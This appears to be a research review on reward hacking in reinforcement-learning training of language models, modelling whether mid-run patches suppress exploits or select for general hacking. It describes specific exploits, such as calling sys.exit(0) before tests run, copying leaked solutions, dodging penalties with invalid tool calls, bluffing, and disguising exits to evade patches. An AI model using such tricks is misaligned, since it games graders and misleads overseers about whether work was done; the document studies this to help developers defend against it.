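# Closing loopholes during reinforcement-learning training: does it suppress reward hacking or select for more general hacking?

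## How models learn exploits and how developers patch them in mid-run

Reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning system by trial and error. The system attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the better scores more likely. Once a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks that a program can check, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software. If a flaw in the task or the scoring lets the model score well without doing the work, training makes that behaviour more likely too. Researchers call exploiting such flaws reward hacking.

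Developers often notice reward hacking while a run is still going. Starting again is expensive. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for a single model. Developers therefore have good reason to fix the flaw and continue the run. But the fix changes what earns reward while the model is still learning. It may end the hacking, or it may favour forms of hacking that survive such fixes.

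### One step of training

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For any prompt, it gives each possible next token (a fragment of text) a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. A coding agent's rollout can be a long sequence of reading files, running commands and editing code; Xiaomi's rollouts average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. The environment is the task together with everything the policy can act on, including files and tools. The grader is the program or judging model that gives a finished rollout a numerical score, called the reward.

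Suppose the task is to write a Python function that reports whether one list occurs inside another. The grader appends tests to the submitted code and runs everything as one program. Each test is an assertion, a line that halts the program with an error if the function returns the wrong answer. The reward is 1 if the program finishes without an error and 0 otherwise.

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), begins by drawing a group of rollouts for the same prompt. The company DeepSeek drew sixteen at a time for the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The grader scores each one, and the software then computes each rollout's advantage:

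advantage = reward of the rollout − average reward of its group

GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which rescales the advantages without changing their signs. The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of a rollout with positive advantage slightly more probable in its context, and every token of a rollout with negative advantage slightly less probable. Limits on the size of each change keep one batch from moving the model too far. The updated model then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps for one model, with 32 prompts in each. Xiaomi uses much larger steps, with 1,568 prompts and about 25,000 rollouts in each.

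Now suppose three of the sixteen rollouts contain a correct function and twelve contain an incorrect one. The remaining rollout contains a function that calls `sys.exit(0)`, a Python command that ends the program immediately and signals success. When the first test calls this function, the program stops before any assertion can fail, and the grader gives a reward of 1. Four of the sixteen rollouts have passed, so the average reward is 0.25. All four get the same advantage, +0.75, so the update does not distinguish the exploit from the correct solutions.

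The flaw in the grader is a loophole, and the early exit is an exploit. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers built an environment to induce reward hacking, and it has this loophole. It also has a second loophole, which lets the submitted code recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs without computing anything.

Training can reinforce an exploit more strongly on hard tasks. If no rollout solves the task honestly and one exits early, the average reward is 1/16 and the exploit's advantage rises to +0.94. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in training at Tencent, where early hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. An exploit can also account for a far larger share of rewarded rollouts than of all rollouts. In one early run in *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents across mixed tasks,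 the policy recovered leaked solution code in 12% of all rollouts on one family of programming tasks, but in 43% of the rollouts that earned any reward.

### What a developer can change

On finding an exploit, a developer can fix the environment, tighten the grader, add a penalty for the behaviour, remove the task, or go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. A patch is a change to the environment or grader, made during training, that stops an exploit from earning reward. Applied to the same sixteen rollouts, the options work out as follows:

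| Response | Learning so far | What the exploit then earns | Its advantage in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | 1 | +0.75 |
| Fix the environment | Kept | 0 | −0.19 |
| Tighten the grader | Kept | 0, if the grader catches it | −0.19 |
| Penalise the behaviour | Kept | −1, if the detector catches it | −1.13 |
| Remove the task | Kept | Nothing: the policy never meets the task again | None |
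| Roll back and fix | Discarded back to the saved copy | 0, if the policy finds it again | −0.19, if it recurs |

Developers can change the environment so that an exploit fails, by deleting stray copies of the solution, locking the test files, or running the tests where submitted code cannot interfere with them. They can also tighten the grader, which leaves the exploit possible but withholds the reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both approaches. The model's developers graded each submission in a separate environment and removed later repository history that could expose the reference solution. A judging model then examined every submission that passed the tests, and those it classified as hacks received zero reward. Xiaomi's grader also resets the reward for confirmed hacks to zero before the software recomputes the group average.

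Giving a patched exploit zero reward does not always make the model less likely to use it. Lu and colleagues prove that the exploit receives a negative advantage whenever its group also contains a valid solution. Without a valid solution, every rollout in the group earns zero, so every advantage is zero and the exploit is not penalized. (Xiaomi, like many developers, drops such groups from the update.) On hard tasks, where models learn exploits earliest, a patch may therefore stop the exploit from being reinforced further without reducing how often the model uses it.

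A penalty does not have this gap. If the exploit receives a reward of −1 and fifteen honest failures receive 0, the exploit's advantage is −0.94 even though no rollout solved the task. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Its pipeline used to discard rollouts containing an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model, Composer, learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor's developers then counted those calls as negative examples. However, penalties apply only to what a detector flags. Variants of an exploit that it misses still receive the full reward, and valid solutions that it flags by mistake lose theirs.

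Developers can also remove a task instead of repairing it, which suits tasks that cannot be fixed. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that the grader itself applied the reference solution in 2.5% of cases, and that the affected tasks were removed from the pool. As a general policy, removal can discard too many usable tasks. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of valid solutions, it will flag at least one in a group of sixteen valid solutions 56% of the time, and a strict rule would remove the task after that single flag. When Lu and colleagues removed every flagged task, they lost 98% of their pool within 55 steps. Removal also does not discourage the exploit, because the policy keeps whatever it had already learned from the task.

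Rollback is the only option that undoes learning. It returns the exploit to the probability it had in the saved copy, which may be close to zero. But if the loophole is still open, training will push the same policy toward the exploit again, so developers combine rollback with a fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which developers did this and discarded three days of training.

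### Behaviours on a fitness landscape

Evolutionary biologists commonly use a fitness landscape to picture a process that multiplies whatever does better than average. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a map from each genetic or physical type to its fitness, meaning its reproductive success. Each type is a point, and its fitness is the height of the ground there. Mutation spreads a population to neighbouring points, and selection moves it uphill. Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright proposed the first versions in the early 1930s. Fisher's landscape had a single smooth peak, while Wright's had many peaks separated by valleys, so a population could get stuck on a low peak even with a higher one nearby.

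In training, the type is a behaviour, meaning a way of doing the task, such as solving it properly, exiting early or copying a leaked answer. Fitness is the reward that the behaviour earns. The population is the policy's probability distribution over behaviours. Random sampling provides the variation, and the policy update provides the selection. The advantage fits this analogy well because a behaviour becomes more likely only by earning more than its group's average. The environment, in the biological sense of the conditions that decide which types thrive, is the whole collection of training tasks and their graders. An exploit is a hill in the fitness landscape, a behaviour with high reward, that the developer did not know about.

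A patch removes the extra reward from an exploit while the policy is still using it. This resembles what biologists call a fitness seascape, a fitness landscape that changes over time, which they use to study, for instance, tumours and bacteria under changing drug treatment. The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, organisms carry separate genomes, whereas all of a policy's behaviours come from one set of parameters, so reinforcing one behaviour can alter the others. Second, developers patch an exploit because the policy has begun to use it, which looks more like a host evolving resistance to a parasite.

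### Decline or selection

This account supports two opposing predictions. One is that patching reduces hacking. Once a patch removes an exploit's reward, attempts that use the exploit score below their group's average, and the update makes it rarer. Solving the task properly is rewarded both before and after the patch, so each patch makes it more rewarding relative to hacking. Searching for loopholes also takes effort, and it succeeds less often as loopholes are closed.

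The simplest evidence on this side comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Thaman (2026) gave agents multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, then closed some of the shortcuts. Exploit rates fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, and the models completed just as many tasks. This shows that models exploit less when they have fewer shortcuts, but Thaman tested only finished models, so it doesn't show how patching affects a model that is still learning.

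The other expectation is that patches select for more general hacking. The early exit is a specific exploit that works through one loophole and fails once a developer closes it. A policy could instead read whatever it can find of the grader, work out what the grader fails to check, and submit something that passes. This is a general hacking strategy because it can succeed through many loopholes. A patch against early exits eliminates the reward for that exploit but removes only one of the general strategy's many opportunities. After ten patches, the general strategy may have earned reward throughout, while the ten patched exploits no longer earn any.

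Alibaba's Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" but a result of sustained optimisation against an imperfect measure. In the team's own training, a reviewing model periodically searched recent rollouts for new shortcuts, and the developers added recurring ones to a list of penalised behaviours. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that exploits grew subtler over long sequences of patches.

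Whether patching suppresses hacking or selects for more general hacking depends largely on how many loopholes stay open and how good the policy is at the real task. In a hypothetical example, a general strategy of looking for loopholes finds a usable one in 40% of tasks, while honest work succeeds in 30%. The strategy gets more reward than honest work, so it becomes more common. Once patches cut the 40% to 20%, it gets less reward and becomes less common. Both effects could occur in a single run, with hacking becoming rarer overall while the hacking that remains becomes more general.

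Hacking on the patched tasks should fall whether patches suppress reward hacking or select for more general hacking. Testing policies on held-out loopholes, which are absent from training, can help distinguish the two. If patches suppress hacking, a policy trained through many patches should exploit held-out loopholes less than one trained for equally long without patches. If patches select for general hacking, the patched policy should exploit held-out loopholes more, or find a new exploit faster after each patch. The comparison needs the unpatched policy because training also makes policies more capable, which alone could make them better at finding loopholes.

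Measuring hacking also requires checking the rollouts with a method that was not used in training. With the Qwen Team's monitoring, the measured share of test tasks that its model passed by hacking fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. This is weaker evidence of a decline than it appears, because a pass counted as a hack only if it triggered the monitor, and the penalties in training had relied on the same kind of monitoring. Any shortcuts that the monitor could not recognise would have counted as clean.

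Lu and colleagues kept a separate auditor out of training, and one of their runs shows that results on patched tasks can be misleading. They switched on automated repairs for a policy that was already hacking heavily, and hacking on the training tasks dropped from 88.3% of rollouts to zero within two steps. The same policy still hacked in 85.7% of rollouts on other software tasks whose loopholes were left open. A policy trained without any repairs hacked in 83.0% of rollouts on those tasks, so the result is no sign of selection for general hacking. Rates on held-out loopholes were also close, at 24.2% with late repairs and 26.2% with none, though the comparison is rough because the runs had different histories. The late patches seem to have stopped hacking where they applied but left the policy's general tendency to hack about the same. When the repairs ran from the first step, before hacking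 had taken hold, the rate on held-out loopholes was zero.

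## A model of exploits under changing rewards

A small model from evolutionary biology shows how the timing of patches could matter as much as it did for Lu and colleagues. The model includes only two facts about training, that some behaviours earn more reward than others and that patches change which ones do. Its basic equations are established, but applying them to patches is an analogy, and the numbers in the worked example below are invented.

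### The replicator equation

Sort what the policy might do on a task into a few types, such as honest work, exiting early, or searching the grader for gaps. Let x_i be the share of type i, meaning the probability that a rollout is of that type, and let r_i be the average reward of those rollouts. The average over all rollouts is r_mean. Biologists and game theorists describe competition between types with the replicator equation:

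dx_i/dt = x_i (r_i − r_mean)

The left side is the rate at which the share changes. The bracket is the advantage from the previous section, averaged over many rollouts. A type's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. The change is proportional to the type's current share, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero.

Reinforcement learning can follow this equation exactly. Suppose the policy has an adjustable score y_i for each type and turns the scores into shares with the softmax function, which makes x_i proportional to e^(y_i). (Language models choose tokens this way. Giving a whole behaviour a single score is a simplification.) Policy gradient methods move each score according to how much a small change in it would raise the average reward. For a softmax, that slope is

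x_i (r_i − r_mean)

The natural policy gradient corrects the slope for how strongly each score affects the shares. With a softmax, this correction cancels the leading factor x_i, so each score changes at the rate r_i − r_mean and the shares follow the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) notes the same equivalence for a policy that mixes several fixed behaviours.

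Plain policy gradient keeps the factor x_i. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that this factor makes rare behaviours change more slowly. For example, training adjusts the score of a type with a 1% share at a hundredth of the speed it would without the factor. The factor arises because an update can act only on behaviours that appear in the sampled batch, and rare ones seldom do. An algorithm can compensate by dividing each update by the probability of the sampled action, but *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this makes the updates noisier.

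GRPO makes no such correction. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives its average behaviour for a policy that chooses between good and bad answers. If p is the share of bad answers, p changes at a speed proportional to p(1 − p) under the replicator equation, while its speed under GRPO contains the square of that product. With two types, p moves in the same direction under both, so the replicator equation is a good guide to which type wins, though it predicts poorly how long that takes.

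Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning selects among behaviours in a real language model. They first taught a 1-billion-parameter model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Training on A questions alone raised the probability of Alice to almost 1. Accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although A and B questions differed only in their label. But the researchers had built the two characters into the model, and exploits in an ordinary run may not fall into such distinct types.

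### Rewards that vary with time

Now let the rewards vary. The logarithm of a type's share grows at the rate r_i − r_mean. Subtracting one type's rate from another's cancels the average:

d/dt ln(x_i / x_j) = r_i(t) − r_j(t)

Adding this up from the start of training to time T gives

ln(x_i(T) / x_j(T)) = ln(x_i(0) / x_j(0)) + ∫ (r_i(t) − r_j(t)) dt

The ratio of two behaviours therefore depends on their starting ratio and on how much more reward one has accumulated than the other. In the long run, the behaviour with the higher time-averaged reward dominates. One unit of time is the amount of training in which a reward lead of 1 multiplies the ratio by e, or about 2.7.

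Biologists use a different average, the geometric mean, for changing environments. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, describe the simplest case, a large population of two asexual types in which an individual's number of offspring depends on its type and the state of the environment. Growth compounds across generations, so a type that grows by 50% in one generation and shrinks by 50% in the next ends at 75% of its original size, even though its arithmetic mean growth rate is zero. The geometric mean captures this loss because it is the nth root of the product of the growth factors over n generations.

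The same arithmetic explains bet-hedging, in which organisms accept a lower average number of offspring in exchange for less variation. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* gives the example of desert annuals, which keep some of their seeds dormant even in good years. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* revisits a numerical case in which a rich habitat multiplies a population by 1.2 with probability 2/3 and by 0.7 with probability 1/3, while a poor but stable habitat always multiplies it by 0.98. Organisms that send all their offspring to the rich habitat have an arithmetic mean of 1.033 and a geometric mean of 1.0027. Sending a fifth to the poor habitat lowers the arithmetic mean to 1.023 but raises the geometric mean to 1.0034, so the cautious type outgrows the other in the long run.

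Reward, by contrast, acts as the logarithm of fitness, because the policy's scores add up rewards and the shares depend on e raised to those scores. The plain average of log fitness is the logarithm of the geometric mean, so the plain time average of reward decides the outcome. An exploit whose reward alternates between 1 and 0 therefore does as well as one that always earns 0.5, and a behaviour gains nothing by hedging against fluctuations. An organism that leaves no offspring for one generation dies out, whereas a patched exploit that earns zero only loses share to behaviours that still earn something.

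Parks and colleagues trace the fitness seascape, the changing landscape described in the previous section, to David Merrell in 1994. They write it as F(g) = f(g, e(t)), where g is the genotype and e(t) is the state of the environment. In training, e(t) would be the list of loopholes still open. In *From fitness landscapes to seascapes*, Mustonen and Lässig developed the formal theory, which treats adaptation as a response to selection that keeps changing.

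Barzdukas and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. They built a model from examples of three types, which answered questions dated up to 2024 (80% of examples), 2025 (15%) or 2026 (5%) and refused later ones. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the 2025 type's share rose to 81%. After a second round on 2026 questions, the 2026 type's share rose to 96%. The 2026 type had earned reward in both rounds, but it was rare at first. It took over only when the second round stopped rewarding its more common competitor. A general hacking strategy could benefit from a patch in the same way.

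### A worked example

Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.3, because the policy solves 30% of its tasks. A specific exploit earns 1 while its loophole is open and 0 after a patch. A general hacking strategy earns 0.7 both before and after the patch. The policy initially does honest work 98.9% of the time, uses the specific exploit 1% of the time and uses the general strategy 0.1% of the time.

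Without patches, the specific exploit gains 0.3 per unit of time on the general strategy and 0.7 on honest work, so it becomes dominant. If a patch arrives at time 10, the exploit starts losing 0.7 per unit of time to the general strategy, which erases its earlier gain on that strategy in about four units. The general strategy gains 0.4 per unit of time on honest work both before and after the patch.

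| Time | Honest work | Specific exploit | General strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 (patch) | 8.2% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 30.6% | 41.6% | 27.8% |
| 20 | 21.9% | 12.1% | 66.0% |
| 30 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 99.4% |

The middle of the table would mislead a developer into thinking the patch is working. In the seven units after the patch, honest work rises from 8% to 31% and total hacking falls from 92% to 69%, but only because honest work earns more than the patched exploit. Once the general strategy lifts the average reward above 0.3, honest work starts to decline.

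Unlearning can also take longer than learning. In ten units with the loophole open, the exploit gains 7 relative to honest work. After the patch it loses 0.3 per unit, so it takes about 23 more units to return to its original ratio with honest work.

If similar loopholes keep opening and closing, and the same exploit works on all of them, the exploit's average reward is the fraction of time that one of them is open. Above 70%, the exploit earns more than the general strategy. Between 30% and 70%, it earns less than the general strategy but more than honest work, and below 30% it earns less than both. Faster patching alone would therefore replace specific hacking with general hacking, as long as the general strategy keeps earning 0.7.

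### When hacking dies out

That last assumption is too pessimistic, because each patch may also remove an exploit that the general strategy could have found, and the policy may get better at honest work. Let g(t) be the general strategy's reward and h(t) be honest work's reward. The log ratio of general hacking to honest work changes by the integral of g − h. General hacking therefore declines relative to honest work whenever g is below h, and it dies out if g eventually stays below h by some fixed margin.

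How completely the patches close loopholes determines how low g can fall, and how quickly they arrive determines how large a lead the general strategy builds first. Consider an example without the specific exploit, starting with 0.1% general hacking and 99.9% honest work. If a patch arrives every 10 units and closes 20% of the general strategy's remaining opportunities, that strategy's reward falls from 0.7 to 0.56, 0.45, 0.36 and 0.29. Honest work therefore earns more only after the fourth patch, at time 40. By then the general strategy has a lead of 8.7 in accumulated reward, which multiplies its ratio to honest work by about 5,800.

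| Patches | Honest work earns | Peak share of general hacking | Does it die out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 units, each closing 20% | 0.3 | 85% | Yes |
| Every 5 units, each closing 20% | 0.3 | 7% | Yes |
| Every 20 units, each closing 20% | 0.3 | Over 99.9% | Yes |
| Every 10 units, each closing 40% | 0.3 | 15% | Yes |
| Every 10 units, each closing 20% | 0.3, rising by 0.05 after each interval | 42% | Yes |
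| Any schedule that leaves half the opportunities open for good | 0.3 | Approaches 100% | No |

Halving the time between patches cuts the peak from 85% to 7% because the accumulated lead appears in an exponent. In the last row, the general strategy still earns 0.35 after every possible patch, so only better honest performance can keep honest work from losing out, however fast the patches come. "Dies out" also assumes that training lasts long enough. In the first row, general hacking does not return to its starting share until about time 106, and a run that stopped at time 40 would produce a policy that mostly hacks.

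Lu and colleagues' runs fit this account of speed. Without repairs, hacking surged around step 72. With repairs, the average hacking rate over the run was 0.06%, rising to 0.21% when each repair took effect 20 steps late and 0.38% when the delay was 50 steps. Hacking stayed rare even with the longer delay because the repairs still took effect before the surge.

In their experiments, hacking also depended on how many tasks were repaired. Repairing 9 of the 256 tasks before training left average hacking at 37.2%, about the same as with no repairs. Repairing 192 brought it down to 0.05%, although the other 64 tasks stayed exploitable. These 64 may have been too few for hacking ever to be advantageous, or hacking may have been growing too slowly to show. The run lasted only 160 steps, which is too short to tell which explanation is right.

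It is hard to tell from the number of patches which row of the table a real run resembles. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one run, in addition to audits before it began. In the model, the outcome depends on how much each fix lowered the reward for looking for loopholes and how far the policy had learned to look for them by the time of the fix.

Some reward schemes prevent patches from lowering the reward for finding exploits. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* patched every successful exploit after each training iteration, but set rewards by ranking the remaining strategies against one another. The best strategy that complied with the patches earned close to the maximum reward, however small its actual gain. Patches could therefore make exploits less profitable in the simulated society without lowering the policy's reward for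 finding them.

In the table, improvement at honest work is also automatic. In practice, a policy gets better at honest work by attempting it, so an exploit that reduces honest attempts also slows the improvement that could displace the exploit. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this competition with a 3-billion-parameter model and logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. When the statement did not follow, the model could bluff by claiming that it did, which always earned a fixed reward. It could also try to show that the statement did not follow, which earned a larger reward, but only if a checking program accepted the answer.

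In one set of runs, honest attempts started with 95% of the bluff's expected reward. With fixed rewards, the replicator equation predicts that bluffing wins. The share of honest attempts fell at first in all four runs, but it recovered to 68–85% because practice raised their success rate from 77% to 86–87%, which brought their expected reward above the bluff's. When honest attempts started with 80% of the bluff's expected reward, bluffing won every time.

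To isolate the effect of practice, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. All nine control runs that started below the bluff's reward collapsed into bluffing. Of the nine matching runs with the real checker, five stayed honest, two collapsed and two ended in between.

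The same experiments suggest that it helps to build honest skill before the incentive to hack is strong. In one run, the researchers rewarded honest attempts generously for 100 steps, then cut that reward to the 95% level. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps, whereas models trained at the 95% level from the beginning fell to 6–48% before recovering. A loophole that opens late, after the policy has become good at the task, should therefore be less dangerous than one that is open from the start. The speed of patching can then affect whether honest or hacking behavior prevails in the end, as well as how high hacking peaks, because an early patch protects the practice that raises h.

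All the schedules above are fixed in advance, whereas in practice an exploit's own success brings on the patch.

### Why patched exploits linger

Under the replicator equation, the ratio of a patched exploit to honest work shrinks by a constant fraction in each unit of time. If honest work receives a reward of 0.3, the exploit takes about 8 units to fall from 10% of rollouts to 1%, and another 8 to fall to 0.1%.

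Plain policy gradient is much slower. If x is the exploit's share and everything else is honest work earning h, Hennes and colleagues' equation becomes

dx/dt = −2h x² (1 − x)²

When x is small, 1/x grows by about 2h per unit of time, so each tenfold drop takes about ten times as long as the one before. Falling from 10% to 1% takes about 160 units, and from 1% to 0.1% about 1,500. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern for GRPO, where the bad share shrinks in proportion to 1/t, or to 1/t² if the grader never rejects a good answer.

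Sampling again explains the slowdown. With sixteen rollouts per prompt, an exploit with a share of 0.1% appears in only about 1.6% of groups, and nothing discourages it in the groups where it isn't sampled.

A patched exploit can therefore return. Suppose an exploit makes up 50% of rollouts when it is patched, and the loophole stays closed for 100 units of time. Under the replicator equation, its share would fall to about one rollout in ten trillion, and in practice the policy would never sample it again. Under plain policy gradient, its share would fall to 1.9%, enough to appear in about a quarter of groups of sixteen rollouts. If a similar loophole then opens and the exploit earns a reward of 1 again, its share returns to 50% in 43 units. Rad and colleagues point out that a behaviour with a share of exactly zero could never return this way, but a softmax never gives a behaviour a share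 of exactly zero.

An exploit that dominates at the time of the patch is also slow to start declining. Hennes and colleagues show this with a coin-matching game. The learner earns 1 for matching its opponent and −1 otherwise, and the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the learner almost always plays heads. After the switch, its average reward is close to −1, so heads looks barely worse than average, and it plays tails too rarely to learn quickly that tails now wins. When the researchers added a third, useless action, the learner's total shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of a learner that followed the replicator equation stayed constant.

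Even the replicator equation adapts slowly compared with some learning rules. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) changed the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors every 3,000 iterations and reported that replicator-style learners slowed sharply after a change, because the values they had accumulated still reflected the old game. A competing learning rule kept adjusting quickly.

After Lu and colleagues' late repairs, measured hacking on the training tasks stopped almost at once. This need not contradict the account above, because they counted a rollout as a hack only if it passed the tests, and a patched exploit no longer passes. The measured rate could therefore reach zero on those tasks without the policy changing its behaviour. After 80 steps of repairs, the policy still hacked in most rollouts on unrepaired tasks, so much of the behaviour was probably still there.

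Plain policy gradient also favors whatever is already common. If an exploit and a correct solution both earn a reward of 1, the replicator equation keeps their ratio constant, but Barzdukas and colleagues prove that plain gradient ascent steadily increases the lead of the more common one. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a general condition for hacks to grow as a share of rewarded answers, and one of its terms increases with that share. For a policy with only three adjustable scores, one each for correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, the condition means that hacks gain on correct answers once they make up more than half of rewarded answers. A patch applied before hacks reach that share has less to undo.

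### Has anyone fitted the model to a real run?

No published study appears to have fitted this model to a run in which developers patched loopholes. The closest work is by Bottman and Oblomkov, who fitted three constants to runs far from the point where bluffing and honest attempts earn the same reward, then used them to predict results near it. When honest attempts started at 80% of the bluff's reward, the predicted chance of staying honest was 0, and none of three runs did. At 93%, the predicted chance was 15–59%, and one of two runs stayed honest. At 95%, it was 100%, and all four did. For harder puzzles, they predicted in advance that each run had a 4–13% chance of recovering, and none of the three did. The two runs at 93% looked alike for the first 30 steps and then diverged, so near the threshold even a well-fitted model can predict only probabilities. These experiments had no patches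 and only one way to cheat, so they could not show one exploit replacing another.

Other tests have checked only parts of the theory. Rad and colleagues predict that wrong answers die out if the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and take over if it accepts wrong ones more often. In their code-generation experiments with artificial grading errors, accuracy rose and fell as predicted. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small models for 400 steps using a real test suite with natural errors and about three tests per task. The share of wrong programs that earned reward stayed flat in two of the models and declined in the third.

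The flat shares may result from grouping all wrong answers into one type rather than from a failure of the theory. Rad and colleagues' artificial errors occasionally reward any wrong answer, whereas a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. That program earns as much as a correct one, so the replicator equation predicts that the ratio between them will stay the same. Anyone fitting the model to a real run would also have to choose how finely to divide behaviours into types, and to allow for training on one exploit changing the odds of another, which the model ignores.

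*Inferring fitness seascapes from evolutionary histories* (Gao, Lee and Barton, 2025) estimated how selection on HIV changed over time within individual patients, using only genetic sequences from the virus. A developer could do something similar with stored rollouts by classifying them into types and plotting the log ratio of each exploit's frequency to that of honest work over training. Under the replicator equation, the slope for a patched exploit should drop in proportion to the reward the patch removed. If a general hacking strategy is benefiting from the patches, its ratio to honest work should keep rising through them.

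## Host-parasite coevolution in models and in the laboratory

Exploits prompt patches, and the patches then change which exploits work. This resembles coevolution, the mutual adaptation that biologists have studied most closely in parasites and their hosts. An exploit corresponds to a parasite, the environment and grader to its host, and a patch to newly evolved resistance. Whether patches favour general hacking then corresponds to whether parasites come to infect more kinds of host when the hosts keep evolving resistance, which biologists have tested in the laboratory.

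The comparison understates what developers can do. A bacterium becomes resistant through a chance mutation, which spreads only because resistant bacteria leave more descendants. A developer can design a patch, install it in every environment at once and close loopholes that the policy has not yet found. But a developer has to recognise a loophole before patching it, whereas a parasite harms its hosts, and so selects for resistance, even if no one detects it.

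### Which parasites can infect which hosts

Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, surveyed 219 theoretical papers and found that two assumptions matter most to a model's outcome: whether the numbers of hosts and parasites can change, and which parasites can infect which hosts (the infection scheme). Most models use one of two infection schemes, which Retel, Märkle and colleagues (2019), in *Ecological and Evolutionary Processes Shaping Viral Genetic Diversity*, describe as opposite ends of a continuum. Viruses that infect bacteria span the whole continuum.

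In the matching-allele scheme, each parasite infects only the host type that it matches. (An allele is a variant of a gene.) Three graders with unrelated weaknesses would fit this scheme:

| Exploit | Tests run inside the submitted program | A judging model reads the answer | The output must equal a stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit before the tests run | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Persuade the judge | Fails | Works | Fails |
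| Find and copy the stored answer | Fails | Fails | Works |

A host that changes type escapes its old parasite but becomes vulnerable to another. Similarly, a developer who replaces the tests with a judging model stops hacks that exploit the tests but allows hacks that exploit the judge.

The gene-for-gene scheme goes back to Harold Flor's discovery that flax and flax rust, a fungus, have complementary genes for resistance and infectivity. The parasite can overcome each resistance gene with a corresponding gene of its own, and it infects any host whose resistance genes it can all overcome. Suppose developers have two patches against early exits. Patch 1 rejects programs that contain the text of the exit command, and patch 2 requires a completion message. A policy could get round patch 1 by disguising the command and round patch 2 by printing the message before it exits:

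| Exploit | No patch | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Both patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exit | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Disguised exit | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Message, then plain exit | Works | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Message, then disguised exit | Works | Works | Works | Works |

The exploits' successes are nested. The last exploit works wherever any other does, and the plain exit works only where all the others do. Parasites under this scheme can therefore differ in generality, whereas matching-allele parasites are all equally specialised.

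### Fluctuations and arms races

Matching alleles tend to produce fluctuating selection dynamics, in which specialised types rise and fall in turn. Retel and colleagues explain the cycle with two host types, A and B. While A is common, parasites that infect A do best. Few parasites can then infect B, so B spreads. Once B is common, parasites that infect B have the advantage, but no parasite in the cycle becomes more general. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, because a type does worse as it becomes more common.

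Training would probably not produce a full cycle. Developers have little reason to reopen a loophole, so a patched exploit stays useless unless new environments bring back the same flaw. Buckingham and Ashby mention a similar possibility in which parasites chase hosts from one type to the next and never return to an earlier one. The equivalent in training is a series of specific exploits, each replacing the last.

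Gene-for-gene models favour arms races, in which hosts resist an ever wider range of parasites and parasites infect an ever wider range of hosts. If infectivity genes have no drawback, the parasite that has all of them is always the fittest. Most models therefore give them one, such as slower reproduction, which allows a wider range of outcomes. The populations may settle at a stable mixture, or parasites with broad and narrow host ranges may alternate slowly. Broad-range parasites spread while most hosts are resistant. Hosts then gain little from resistance that no longer works, and if it has a drawback they lose it, which lets the faster-growing narrow-range parasites return.

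An arms race in training could end if the tricks for getting round patches reduce an exploit's reward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plain exploit gets a reward of 1 where it works and that each trick lowers this by 0.1, perhaps because more complicated programs fail more often. If developers have installed one patch in a fraction f of the environments, the plain exploit gets 1 − f on average and the version with the trick gets 0.9 everywhere. The trick raises the average reward only when f is above 10%.

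Now suppose developers install every patch everywhere. An exploit that can get round k patches earns 1 − 0.1k. If honest work earns 0.3, the exploit earns the same with seven patches and less with eight. If the policy has learned to solve 60% of its tasks, honest work earns 0.6 and five patches are enough. If the tricks don't reduce the reward, no number of patches is enough, and each patch helps only until the policy finds the trick that defeats it.

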